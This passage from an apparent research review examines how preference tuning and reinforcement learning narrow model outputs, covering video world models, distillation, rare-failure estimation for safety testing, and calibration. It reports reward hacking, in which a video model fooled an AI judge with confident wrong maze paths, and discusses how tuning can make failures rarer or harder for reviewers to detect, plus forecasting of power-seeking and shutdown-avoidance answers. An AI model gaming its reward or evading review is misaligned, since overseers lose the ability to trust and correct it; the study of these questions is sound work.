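With p at 0.6, a model that matches reality agrees 52 per cent of the time, while one that always shows contact agrees 60 per cent. The expected reward is again linear in the model's probabilities, so always showing contact scores best. A KL penalty limits this shift but does not remove it. With a reward of 1 for agreement, a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that shows contact 60 per cent of the time, the optimum shows it about 92 per cent of the time.

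Li and Chen found this pattern in models from PISA, a project that trained the video model Open-Sora on videos of falling objects. A single frame doesn't show how far away an object is, so the object could land at a range of times. After SFT, PISA's developers rewarded the model for matching the object's outline, motion or depth in recordings. Li and Chen generated 128 videos from each of 50 first frames and compared the spread of landing times with the spread from a simulator. The table combines their results with the developers' published errors on real videos.

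| Training | Trajectory error (× 0.01) | Spread of landing times (simulator = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.6 | 0.81 |
| SFT, then reward for outline | 7.5 | 0.74 |
| SFT, then reward for motion | 6.7 | 0.63 |
| SFT, then reward for depth | 6.7 | 0.66 |

The two versions that became much more accurate also lost the most spread. We would expect this from the contact example, but three versions are too few to establish a general relationship.

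iVideoGPT, a model that predicts videos of robots, shows a similar result. Reinforcement learning that rewarded similarity to recordings lowered its perceptual error on a single attempt from 14.8 to 13.4. When Li and Chen kept the closest of many attempts, the original model overtook the trained one at 50 attempts, and at 100 its error was 12.05, compared with 12.35 for the trained model. The same reversal occurs in language models when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves results on a single attempt but worsens them over many attempts.

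### Comparing videos from the same first frame

Li and Chen's method, SibPO, also compares each video with its "siblings", the other videos the model generated from the same frame with independent noise. In the simplest version, a video scores 1 if it agrees with the recording and 0 otherwise, and its reward is that score minus the share of its siblings with the same outcome.

In the cloth example, a video with contact then gets an average reward of 0.6 − p, and one without contact gets 0.4 − (1 − p), or p − 0.6. If the model shows contact 80 per cent of the time (p = 0.8), the reward is −0.2 for contact and +0.2 for no contact, so training makes contact less common. At 60 per cent, both rewards are zero and the frequencies stop changing.

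The full version multiplies both parts of the reward by an estimate of one divided by the outcome's frequency, which brings nearly lost outcomes back faster. In small groups, using this weight without subtracting the siblings' share can still lose outcomes. Li and Chen calculate that with groups of four, an object that could land in any of six frames would never land in the earliest or the latest, though these should account for 5 and 10 per cent of landings.

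Ordinary training choices can undo the correction. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. When there are only two outcomes, this produces the same updates as a reward without the sibling comparison. DanceGRPO gives every video in a group the same starting noise, so siblings are alike in whatever that noise determines. In four models, the starting noise accounted for 42 to 72 per cent of the variation in whether an object had landed by a given frame. SibPO therefore uses independent noise for each video and centres and scales the rewards differently.

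Li and Chen trained Nvidia's video model Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B with several methods. Flow-GRPO rewards only agreement with the recording. In the table, "timing error" is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of generated and simulated landing times, averaged over the 50 frames.

| Training | Timing error | Spread (simulator = 1) | Trajectory error (× 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.71 | 12.0 |
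| SFT | 0.302 | 0.81 | 9.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.329 | 0.55 | 8.9 |
| Flow-GRPO with a forward KL penalty | 0.276 | 0.73 | 9.1 |
| Flow-GRPO with looser sampling | 0.297 | 0.95 | 9.9 |
| SibPO, simplest version | 0.256 | 0.80 | 9.0 |
| SibPO | 0.241 | 0.86 | 8.9 |

Objects in the original model's videos landed too late, and correcting this delay accounted for much of the fall in timing error. SibPO matched Flow-GRPO's accuracy on single videos and widened the spread. The simplest version of SibPO did almost as well, so most of SibPO's advantage came from the comparison with siblings.

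Looser sampling brought Flow-GRPO's overall spread of landing times close to the right level, but the times varied too much when the frame left little doubt about the outcome and too little when it left a lot. Another method, DiverseGRPO, rewards videos for looking different from each other, but its spread of landing times was only 0.58, so varied appearance evidently doesn't produce varied outcomes.

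On three of four video models, SibPO's timing errors were 9 to 10 per cent lower than those of the best method outside its own family. It had no clear advantage on the fourth. On kinds of event not covered in training, such as bowling and throwing dice, it was not clearly better than the original Cosmos model.

The robot experiment tested whether outcome frequencies matter in practice. Researchers can estimate how often a robot's control program would succeed by running it inside a world model. Li and Chen did this with iVideoGPT for five programs on ten tasks and compared the estimates with success rates on real robots. The average error was 17.2 percentage points for the original model, 14.3 after training on similarity to recordings, 12.9 for the best published alternative and 11.2 for SibPO. Training on similarity alone tended to give the largest errors on tasks that succeed about half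 the time, where a model that always shows the same outcome estimates a success rate of 0 or 100 per cent.

All these rewards compare generated videos with recordings and involve no human preferences. SibPO also depends on the recordings to show how often each kind of video should appear. Preference data can't show this, because they only record which of two videos people liked better.

### Human preferences and still videos

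The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes VideoReward, a reward model trained on human comparisons. It scores visual quality, motion quality and fit with the prompt separately, but does not score diversity.

Methods for tuning video models have also concentrated on quality. Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025) reviewed several in *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*. By their account, VideoDPO balances visual quality against fit with the prompt, Flow-DPO improves smoothness and fit, and DanceGRPO aims for coherent motion, but none addresses the diversity of outputs.

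In *DenseDPO* (2025), a model tuned with ordinary DPO on human labels improved on both the original model and an SFT version in every respect except motion. In one example, DPO corrected a figure's malformed limbs but left the figure almost still. The paper attributes this to a bias in the preference data. Movement gives a model more chances to make visible mistakes, so raters may often have good reason to choose the stiller of two clips.

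DenseDPO addresses this problem by comparing videos with similar motion and collecting judgments at different points in each clip. It produced significantly more motion than ordinary DPO and matched it in other respects, using 10,000 labelled videos instead of 30,000. Participants in the human evaluation compared videos on fit with the prompt, visual quality, consistency over time and amount of motion, but none of these measures how much videos for the same prompt differ from one another.

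DPO does not always reduce motion. Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reg-DPO*, tuned Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters, to generate video from a given image. Before tuning, 52.1 per cent of its videos counted as moving. After DPO on human-labelled pairs, the share was 54.6 per cent, but the difference is only about 12 videos out of 495 and could be chance. DPO on pairs in which the real video was always preferred to a generated one gave 56.8 per cent, while SFT on the real videos lowered the share to 46.9 per cent. On a second dataset, SFT lowered it from 68.2 to 59.4 per cent and DPO left it unchanged.

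The developers had removed static scenes from the real videos, but SFT still reduced motion, so the choice of examples alone can't explain why DPO preserved it. Du and colleagues report quality and motion but no measure of diversity, so we can't tell whether the videos became more or less alike.

### When the reward model favours stillness

A reward model can make videos more static even if raters don't favour stillness. Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes this with HPSv3, the image reward model that gave low scores to unconventional pictures. HPSv3 rates frames one at a time, so a polished still image repeated for five seconds can score very highly. Meituan added a separate motion reward to counteract this. It also used greyscale videos as input to the motion model, which had come to give higher scores to particular colours.

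Rewards that account for motion can also fail. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports that reward-guided tuning of a video editor reduced motion by 61 per cent, while a score for fit with the text improved. When the researchers tampered with the motion in clips, an existing motion-quality score matched the majority view of human judges only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a new model trained to detect motion. The loss of motion in this case seems to come mainly from the reward model rather than from people's taste.

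Inconsistent labels may contribute to narrowing. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes SoliReward, a project whose developers found that annotators often disagree about the same pair of videos, which leads reward models to learn superficial shortcuts. The developers instead ask annotators whether each video is good enough on its own, then build pairs from videos for different prompts.

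Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, measured motion and spread in the same training run. They tuned a small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 against a fixed reward model that scores videos in the generator's compressed internal format. The reward model had been trained on preference pairs from the VideoDPO dataset. According to Du and colleagues, VideoDPO combines several quality measures into one score, so these pairs may reflect human preferences only indirectly.

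| Training steps | Reward | Videos with motion | Image quality | Consistency of subject | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68% | 67.9 | 96.4 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54% | 67.1 | 97.0 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 28% | 64.2 | 97.6 | 0.74 |

"Spread" is the distance from each generated video to its ten nearest neighbours, divided by the same distance for real videos. It fell from 1.16 to 0.74, which is clear evidence of narrowing, but only in the features the reward model uses. The comparison also mixes videos for different prompts. Most of the fall happened by step 500, while motion continued to decline afterwards.

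The rising consistency score is misleading because a subject that doesn't move stays consistent from frame to frame. In other runs, Su and colleagues kept retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos. Without further safeguards, motion rose to 84–90 per cent and then fell to 17–19 per cent, while scores for consistency and smoothness ended higher than they started. A benchmark that averages such scores can hide much of the loss of motion.

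CORE, a proposed tuning method, stops seeking a higher reward once a generated video scores as high as a real one for the same prompt. It also keeps the two videos similar in the reward model's features. In the published runs, 82 to 87 per cent of videos had motion, compared with 68 per cent originally. Its developers suggest that the model copies camera and object movement from the real videos.

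### Damage that is not narrowing

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. It can narrow a model's outputs, but it doesn't have to. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model to solve mazes, with another AI model judging the results. The video model learned to show a figure moving smoothly and confidently along wrong paths, and the judge gave these videos high scores. The paper doesn't show that the wrong paths were less varied than before.

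Training can also make videos worse overall. In another run with a fixed reward, Su and colleagues found that motion barely changed, while image quality fell from 67.9 to 60.0. In a run without a term that tied the generator to real data, videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Du and colleagues saw grid-like blurring when they trained with plain DPO for too long. As with likelihood displacement in language models, the loss improved while the model got worse at producing the preferred videos. Adding an SFT term for the preferred video stabilized training.

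The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups blank images, blurry frames and motionless clips under mode collapse. Separating these defects from mode collapse is clearer, because blurry videos may still show different scenes and events, and a model can produce sharp videos that are all nearly the same.

### Distillation

Finished video models can also lose variety when developers speed them up. Distillation trains a "student" model to produce in a few steps what its "teacher" produces in dozens. Distribution matching distillation, a common form that needs no preferences or rewards, has an objective similar to reverse KL divergence, so the student can end up producing mainly the teacher's most common outputs.

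Duan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Uncertainty DMD* using 20 videos for each of 100 prompts. The student models generate a video in short chunks, each depending on the chunks before it. With one type of student, the Vendi score, which measures diversity, fell to 3.6 from the teacher's 4.9. Another student scored 2.6, compared with 4.5 for the original Wan model.

Most of the loss happened at the start of the video. The score recovered to 4.6 when the teacher generated only the first chunk and the student generated the rest, but stayed at 3.6 when they swapped roles. The first chunk sets the layout, viewpoint and initial movement, and differences in the earlier chunks accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variation in the next chunk.

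Motion was more common in the two students' videos, appearing in 31 and 25 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent for the original Wan model. Videos for the same prompt can therefore become much more alike without losing motion, so a study of preference tuning that measures only motion could miss a loss of variety.

Distillation also complicates comparisons between finished products. Meituan tuned LongCat-Video on several rewards and then distilled it, cutting the number of sampling steps from 50 to 16. Comparing the released fast version with the base model would mix the effects of SFT, reward tuning and distillation.

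### Rewarding variety through the prompt

Kazimi and colleagues train directly for variety, but they leave the video model unchanged and train a language model that rewrites the user's prompt. For "a dog is playing with a ball at the beach", one rewritten prompt might specify a poodle, a red ball and a moving camera.

The reward for each new prompt has two parts, one for staying close to the request and one for adding something new. For the second part, the researchers fill a table L with the similarity of every pair of prompts and measure the diversity of the set as log det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. A single prompt scores log 2, or about 0.69. Adding an unrelated prompt raises the score by another 0.69, but adding an exact copy raises it by only 0.41.

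Kazimi and colleagues report more varied sets of videos from Wan2.1 and CogVideoX, and their method also works with closed models such as Google's Veo because it needs access only to the prompt. The video models could evidently already produce this variety when prompted for it. But the variety partly reflects the tendencies of GPT-5-nano, which wrote the example prompts, and the rewritten prompts add details the user didn't request. Rewritten prompts also can't correct how often each outcome occurs, because a prompt that specifies whether the cloth touches the object fixes the outcome that a simulator is supposed to predict.

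## Predictability, oversight and rare failures

A simulator should produce each outcome as often as it really happens, but a company that runs a helpline may want one dependable answer to each question. If a model nearly always responds to a request in the same way, a few samples are enough to learn what it normally does, and repeating the test should give similar results. If training has also made harmful replies less likely, the model is safer as well as easier to describe. This is the main argument that narrowing helps oversight. The argument is strong for ordinary behaviour but weak for failures too rare to appear in a test.

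### Whether tuning reduces harm

At the theoretical optimum, preference tuning divides the odds of a bad reply against a good one by exp(g/β), where g is the gap between their rewards. With a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.69 cuts those odds about a thousandfold. But if raters can't tell that a reply is harmful, it earns the same reward as an equally likeable harmless reply, and the odds between the two stay the same. Tuning reduces harm because the reward penalizes it, not because the outputs narrow, since a model could be very predictable and still give the same bad medical advice every time.

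Real training is also less reliable than the formula. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop the model complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to favour the preferred reply in nearly every training pair, but the replies it wrote itself did not change. DPO's training score compares two fixed texts, while a reply the model writes itself depends heavily on its first token.

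*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) applied DPO with safety data to models that take images as well as text. Scores for recognizing risk rose from below 1.0 to above 1.5 on openly malicious requests, but the gain rarely carried over to the benchmark's standard mode. The paper describes models that react strongly to explicit malice but miss hazardous consequences.

Later training can bring failures back. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* reports a test of one harmful request on a small model, OLMo 2 1B. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before RL with verifiable rewards, but complied about once in 100 afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that further fine-tuning raised the average and maximum toxicity of a Mistral model's answers to harmful requests, and made the toxicity more variable. Both results are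 reasons to repeat safety tests after every later stage of training, though neither concerns preference tuning.

### What a repeatable test can show

Narrowing does make a model's ordinary behaviour easier to describe. If a model gives one kind of reply 95 per cent of the time, 20 samples will contain about 19 of that kind. If it spreads its replies evenly over 50 kinds, 20 samples will miss at least 30 of them. Repeated tests of a narrower model also tend to agree more closely. Yang and colleagues found that tuned models had lower branching factors and steadier scores.

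But a test result can vary for two reasons: replies to the same prompt differ, and prompts differ from each other. Suppose a model fails on prompt x with probability p(x), and P is the average of p(x) over all prompts. Then

P(1 − P) = average of p(x)[1 − p(x)] + variance of p(x)

The left side is the total variation in whether a single reply to a random prompt fails. The first term on the right is the variation among replies to the same prompt, and the second is the variation between prompts. If narrowing shrinks the first term and the overall failure rate stays the same, the second term must grow by the same amount.

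For example, take two models that both fail in 10 per cent of replies. One has a 10 per cent chance of failing on every prompt. The other always fails on 10 per cent of prompts and never fails on the rest. A tester gives each model 100 prompts and draws ten replies to each prompt. The table shows how much the measured failure rate would typically vary (its standard deviation) if the tester repeated the test.

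| Model | Same 100 prompts | 100 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance of failure on every prompt | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Always fails on a tenth of prompts | 0 points | 3.0 points |

The second model's test gives exactly the same result each time it is run on the same prompts, but that result predicts results on new prompts less reliably. Drawing one reply to each of 1,000 prompts brings the variation back down to 0.9 points. When replies to the same prompt hardly differ, testing more prompts is more useful than drawing more replies to each one.

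### Behaviour that depends on the prompt

More prompts of the same kind don't help if real users send a different kind. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model that shows how severe this problem can be. They put a label, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice question, then used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After SFT, the model replied as each character about half the time.

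The researchers then trained the model only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on questions labelled B, although the questions were otherwise identical. Training on B produced the opposite result.

Training rewarded whichever character did best on the training prompts, regardless of how it behaved on others. Anyone who tested only prompts labelled A would have found the model more accurate and more consistent than before.

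A larger version had six labels and 20 characters, and each character answered questions with three of the labels. After training on three labels, the model got about 60 per cent of the questions with those labels right and none of the others. In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

The researchers designed these models to fail in this way, using artificial labels and a reward for correctness instead of preferences. Their experiments show that a model can behave consistently on tested prompts and still fail completely elsewhere, but they don't show how often ordinary preference tuning causes this.

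### One failure in a million

If tuning cuts the rate of a failure from 1 in 1,000 replies to 1 in a million, the harm from it falls a thousandfold, assuming people make the same requests and each failure is equally serious. The table shows how the chance of finding the failure in a test changes.

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one in 10,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one | Expected failures in a billion requests |
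|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | about 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | about 3 million | 1,000 |

A test of 10,000 samples would contain about ten failures for developers to study before tuning, and most likely none after it. A billion requests to the tuned model would still produce about a thousand failures.

A test that finds no failures puts only an upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures in n independent samples, the 95 per cent confidence limit is roughly 3/n, so 10,000 samples without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 3,300. Some published safety tests are smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 samples, which by the same rule allows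 a rate of up to about 1 in 900.

None of this is a reason to prefer a model that fails more often. Developers usually still have the earlier version of the model, in which the failure is easy to observe, and several of the methods below use a less safe version.

An average failure rate of one in a million can also describe very different models. Every request might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, or one request in a million might fail every time. A billion random requests would produce about a thousand failures in both cases. In the second case, though, someone who finds a request that always fails can repeat the failure at will, and a tester who samples only other requests will never see it.

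### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour in a single sample. The paper uses the highest values in a small test to predict the highest values among many more prompts.

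Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

−log Q(n) = C n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants, which Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose C is 30 and k is 0.174, so that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log Q by about a third. The riskiest prompt in 1,000 then has an elicitation probability of about 0.01 per cent. The forecast is 0.24 per cent for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for the riskiest in 100,000.

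Most of the experiments concern requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another AI model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested two chat models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and their base models.

They also forecast how many prompts would exceed a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful reply if each prompt gets a single reply. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to the scores of all test prompts instead of using only the riskiest ones.

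| Forecast | Riskiest ten prompts | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by far more. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the method produced them 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

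Forecasts were more accurate on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points on questions where no test prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50 per cent, which are the cases where developers most need a forecast.

The tests extrapolated to at most a thousand times the number of prompts sampled, but a widely used model might receive millions of times as many prompts as its testers tried. Most of the tests forecast how often a model would produce one specified harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer, because the probability of a single sentence is easy to compute. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They published forecasting errors only for chat and base models combined, so we can't tell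 from them whether tuning makes a model's failures easier to forecast.

The method did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven models. One reason they give is that a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt that appears in a large deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real ones will include about a hundred.

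Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the riskiest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the error. The adjustments are only allowed to lower a prompt's risk, so the model can't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to reduce risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6, although it lowered the worst risks about as much. Making a model safer and making its failures predictable therefore seem to be partly separate goals, and narrowing might achieve one without the other.

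### The risk of a single request

Forecasting across prompts requires a good estimate for each prompt, which can take many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five safety-trained models generate 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Another AI model judged which replies were harmful. The table compares the results with those for a single reply at temperature 0.

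| Model | Requests with a harmful reply at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per request would have missed most of these failures. It would also have scored Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as equally safe.

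The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to have at least one harmful reply even if the model never gave any. Olmo 3's true false-alarm rate must be well below one in 10,000, because the judge flagged none of the 10,000 replies for 82 per cent of the requests. The rate could be higher for models that write more varied refusals.

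Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model is to write it, relative to the altered one. Suppose 20 of 100 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is a thousandth as likely under the original. The estimate for the original is 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

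The researchers also had another AI model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, the estimated probability was zero for the original wording and 14 per cent for the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. Repeated refusals of one wording are therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse another.

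Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst risks across a set of prompts well, using 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast the rest. But a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both parts, so this was easier than predicting responses to new kinds of request.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri selected harmful requests that would pass an ordinary test because the model Qwen3 4B refused them in all of 100 samples. They then divided the requests by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 samples. They measured how often versions between this model and a less safe one complied, and could use this to separate the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. Their method relies on a straight-line trend that they observed in this model and that may not hold in others.

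### What rare failures look like

Reviewers need to know what a model's failures look like as well as how often they occur, so they need realistic examples. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests how efficiently different methods can supply them. The researchers sampled 50 million replies of up to 50 tokens to each of 20 real user prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They searched these one billion replies for seven behaviours that a computer can recognize from the text, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They used the results to build 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's frequency ranges from about 1 in 10 replies to 1 in 100,000.

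Each method has to build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10 per cent of its replies. The benchmark then compares the sampler's examples with real ones using forward and reverse KL divergence, which together penalize missed and unrealistic examples.

No method combined accuracy with low compute. On one swearing task, where about 1 in 18,000 replies contains the behaviour, fine-tuning on real examples achieved divergences of 3.1 and 4.3 but took 3.7 million runs of the model. Choosing among prompts written by another AI model took only 19,000 runs, but both divergences were about 25. At a divergence of 25, the sampler typically makes a real example about 70 billion times too unlikely, so its output is a poor guide to the real failures. Across all the tasks, the lower-compute methods stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, and fine-tuning needed about a million to match them.

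The methods that took little compute also had high divergences on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two behaviours that only an AI judge could recognize than on the main tasks, partly because the replies were longer.

The benchmark also shows how much a behaviour can depend on the prompt. The model mentioned ChatGPT in about 1 in 270 replies to one prompt and 1 in 98,000 replies to another, so neither rate would be a useful estimate of the other.

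### Rarer failures and failures that are harder to detect

People sometimes say that tuning "hides" failures. This can mean that the failures happen less often, or that testers are less likely to notice them when they happen. If a reply fails with probability p, and a reviewer recognizes a failure with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in n samples is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

Dividing either p or d by ten has the same effect on this result, but only dividing p reduces the harm, by nine-tenths. Finding fewer failures in a test therefore doesn't show whether p or d has fallen.

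Preference tuning could plausibly make errors rarer but the remaining ones harder to catch, since it penalizes only what raters or the reward model can recognize. Suppose a model makes an obvious error in 1 of 1,000 replies and a subtle one in 1 of 10,000, and tuning cuts the obvious errors to 1 in a million but leaves the subtle ones unchanged. Total errors fall by a factor of about 11, but subtle errors rise from 9 to 99 per cent of the total, so a reviewer would miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

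No study seems to have counted the same rare failures just before and just after preference tuning, so the claim that tuning hides them is an inference from this arithmetic and from how the reward works.

The closest measurements are from a different kind of training. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on examples of secure code and counted security failures. In one test, the model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand samples from each version of the model typically contained no failures, which was too few to show whether the training had helped. Establishing that it had took a few hundred thousand samples in total. On five longer programming tasks, the failure rate fell by factors of about 13 to 150 between an earlier and a later point in the fine-tuning.

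The ALE method estimates the rates of rare failures from about 1,000 labelled samples. The samples come from a version of the model in which the fine-tuning has been reversed far enough to make failures common. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts. The method requires access to the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which outside testers of a closed model rarely have.

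The failures that remained after fine-tuning sometimes differed in kind from the earlier ones. In one task, the model had to write a program that safely reads a file from an untrusted source. Typical failing programs read the file with an unsafe function. Late in training, every failing program found by direct counting used the safe function but mishandled the resulting error, a less serious fault. In another task, the samples with amplified failures contained none of the programs that failed after fine-tuning, and importance sampling gave estimates 60 to 80 times too low. A tester who looks only for the old failures can therefore miss the remaining ones.

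Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) report in *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour, that such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved and often appear only after widespread use. Those improvements include every change to the models, not just preference tuning, so the observation doesn't show what made the behaviours harder to find.

Rare failures are easier to find after release because users supply the samples. OpenAI has AI systems review millions of real conversations for misbehaviour. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. In some cases, the users apparently hadn't noticed anything wrong. A one-in-a-million failure should occur several times in millions of conversations, but the review can catch it only if the AI reviewer recognizes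 it, and only after it has reached a user.

### The same error in every copy

Narrowing can make errors both less frequent and more alike. A consistent error is easier to reproduce, and a developer can fix it once for every copy of the model. But people often check an answer by asking again, and a model that repeats its mistake will appear to confirm it. Majority voting has the same weakness, as TruthfulQA showed for questions where the most common answer was wrong.

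Many users running copies of one model can also fail together. If 1,000 offices use AI to process the same forms, and each gets 1 per cent of them wrong independently of the others, about ten offices will get any given form wrong. Comparing two offices' results would then usually reveal an error by either one. If all the offices run a model that makes identical mistakes, they all get the same 1 per cent of forms wrong. The average error rate is the same, but comparing offices reveals none of these errors.

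*Rare LLM Behaviours*, a list maintained by members of the forum LessWrong, records that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 tended to use metaphors about goblins and gremlins. This harmless habit could have come from any stage of training, but it shows that successive models can share a quirk, not only copies of one model. To test directly whether preference tuning makes errors more alike, researchers would need to compare the mistakes of several models before and after that stage, at similar levels of accuracy.

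### Calibration

If a model's probabilities were reliable, supervisors could concentrate on the answers most likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with a probability of 70 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training damaged calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the finished model's were much less accurate. The comparison did not separate preference tuning from the rest of post-training, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is not good evidence about preference tuning in current models.

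The theory suggests how preference tuning could cause such damage. Suppose a calibrated base model gives answer A with a probability of 0.7 and answer B with 0.3, and raters prefer the two answers in the same proportions. The reward gap is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal tuned model's odds of giving A over B are (0.7/0.3)^11, or about 11,000 to 1. It gives A with near certainty, although A is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

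This also makes the model more accurate. Before tuning, a sampled answer is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). After tuning, it is right 70 per cent of the time. A user who asks once is better off, but a supervisor who reviews only answers with a probability below 90 per cent would no longer check this answer.

The damage may be reversible. In this example, sampling at a temperature of 11 would restore the original 70–30 split, because it divides the log-odds by 11. Real tuning won't sharpen every answer by the same power, so a single temperature would correct the probabilities only roughly. Supervisors might also look at a model's internal state, since *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* found that simple classifiers could use it to partly predict whether a tuned model's answer would be right.

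## Opinions, styles and perspectives that tuned models leave out

When a request has no single right answer, some of the answers that tuning removes may be ones that people wanted.

### Which variety is worth having

The same request can call for different answers for several reasons. People may reasonably disagree about the answer, as they do about whether a town should build a bypass. The request may leave a creative choice open, such as how a poem begins. Users may have different needs, so a recipe that is good for one may be no use to another. Or the user may have asked for a random result, such as a random number or one draw from a described population.

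These reasons call for different behaviour. Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents want a bypass and 40 per cent don't. A model could argue for the bypass every time, set out both cases in every reply, or argue for it in 60 conversations out of 100 and against it in the other 40. A resident who is undecided would do best with both cases in one reply. A pollster who wants to simulate the town needs the 60 to 40 split. A resident who has to give a speech opposing the bypass needs a model that will argue her side when she asks, whatever it does by default.

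### When one answer is better

If a model gives each opinion as often as people hold it, the answer a user gets depends on luck. Suppose two tenants describe the same dispute with a landlord, and the model tells one to contest the charge and the other to pay it. One of them may lose money by chance, so a consistent answer would be fairer. Dierking and colleagues point out that matching frequencies on every prompt would require a model to change its stance when someone repeats a question. They think it matters more that perspectives appear in the right proportions across many prompts.

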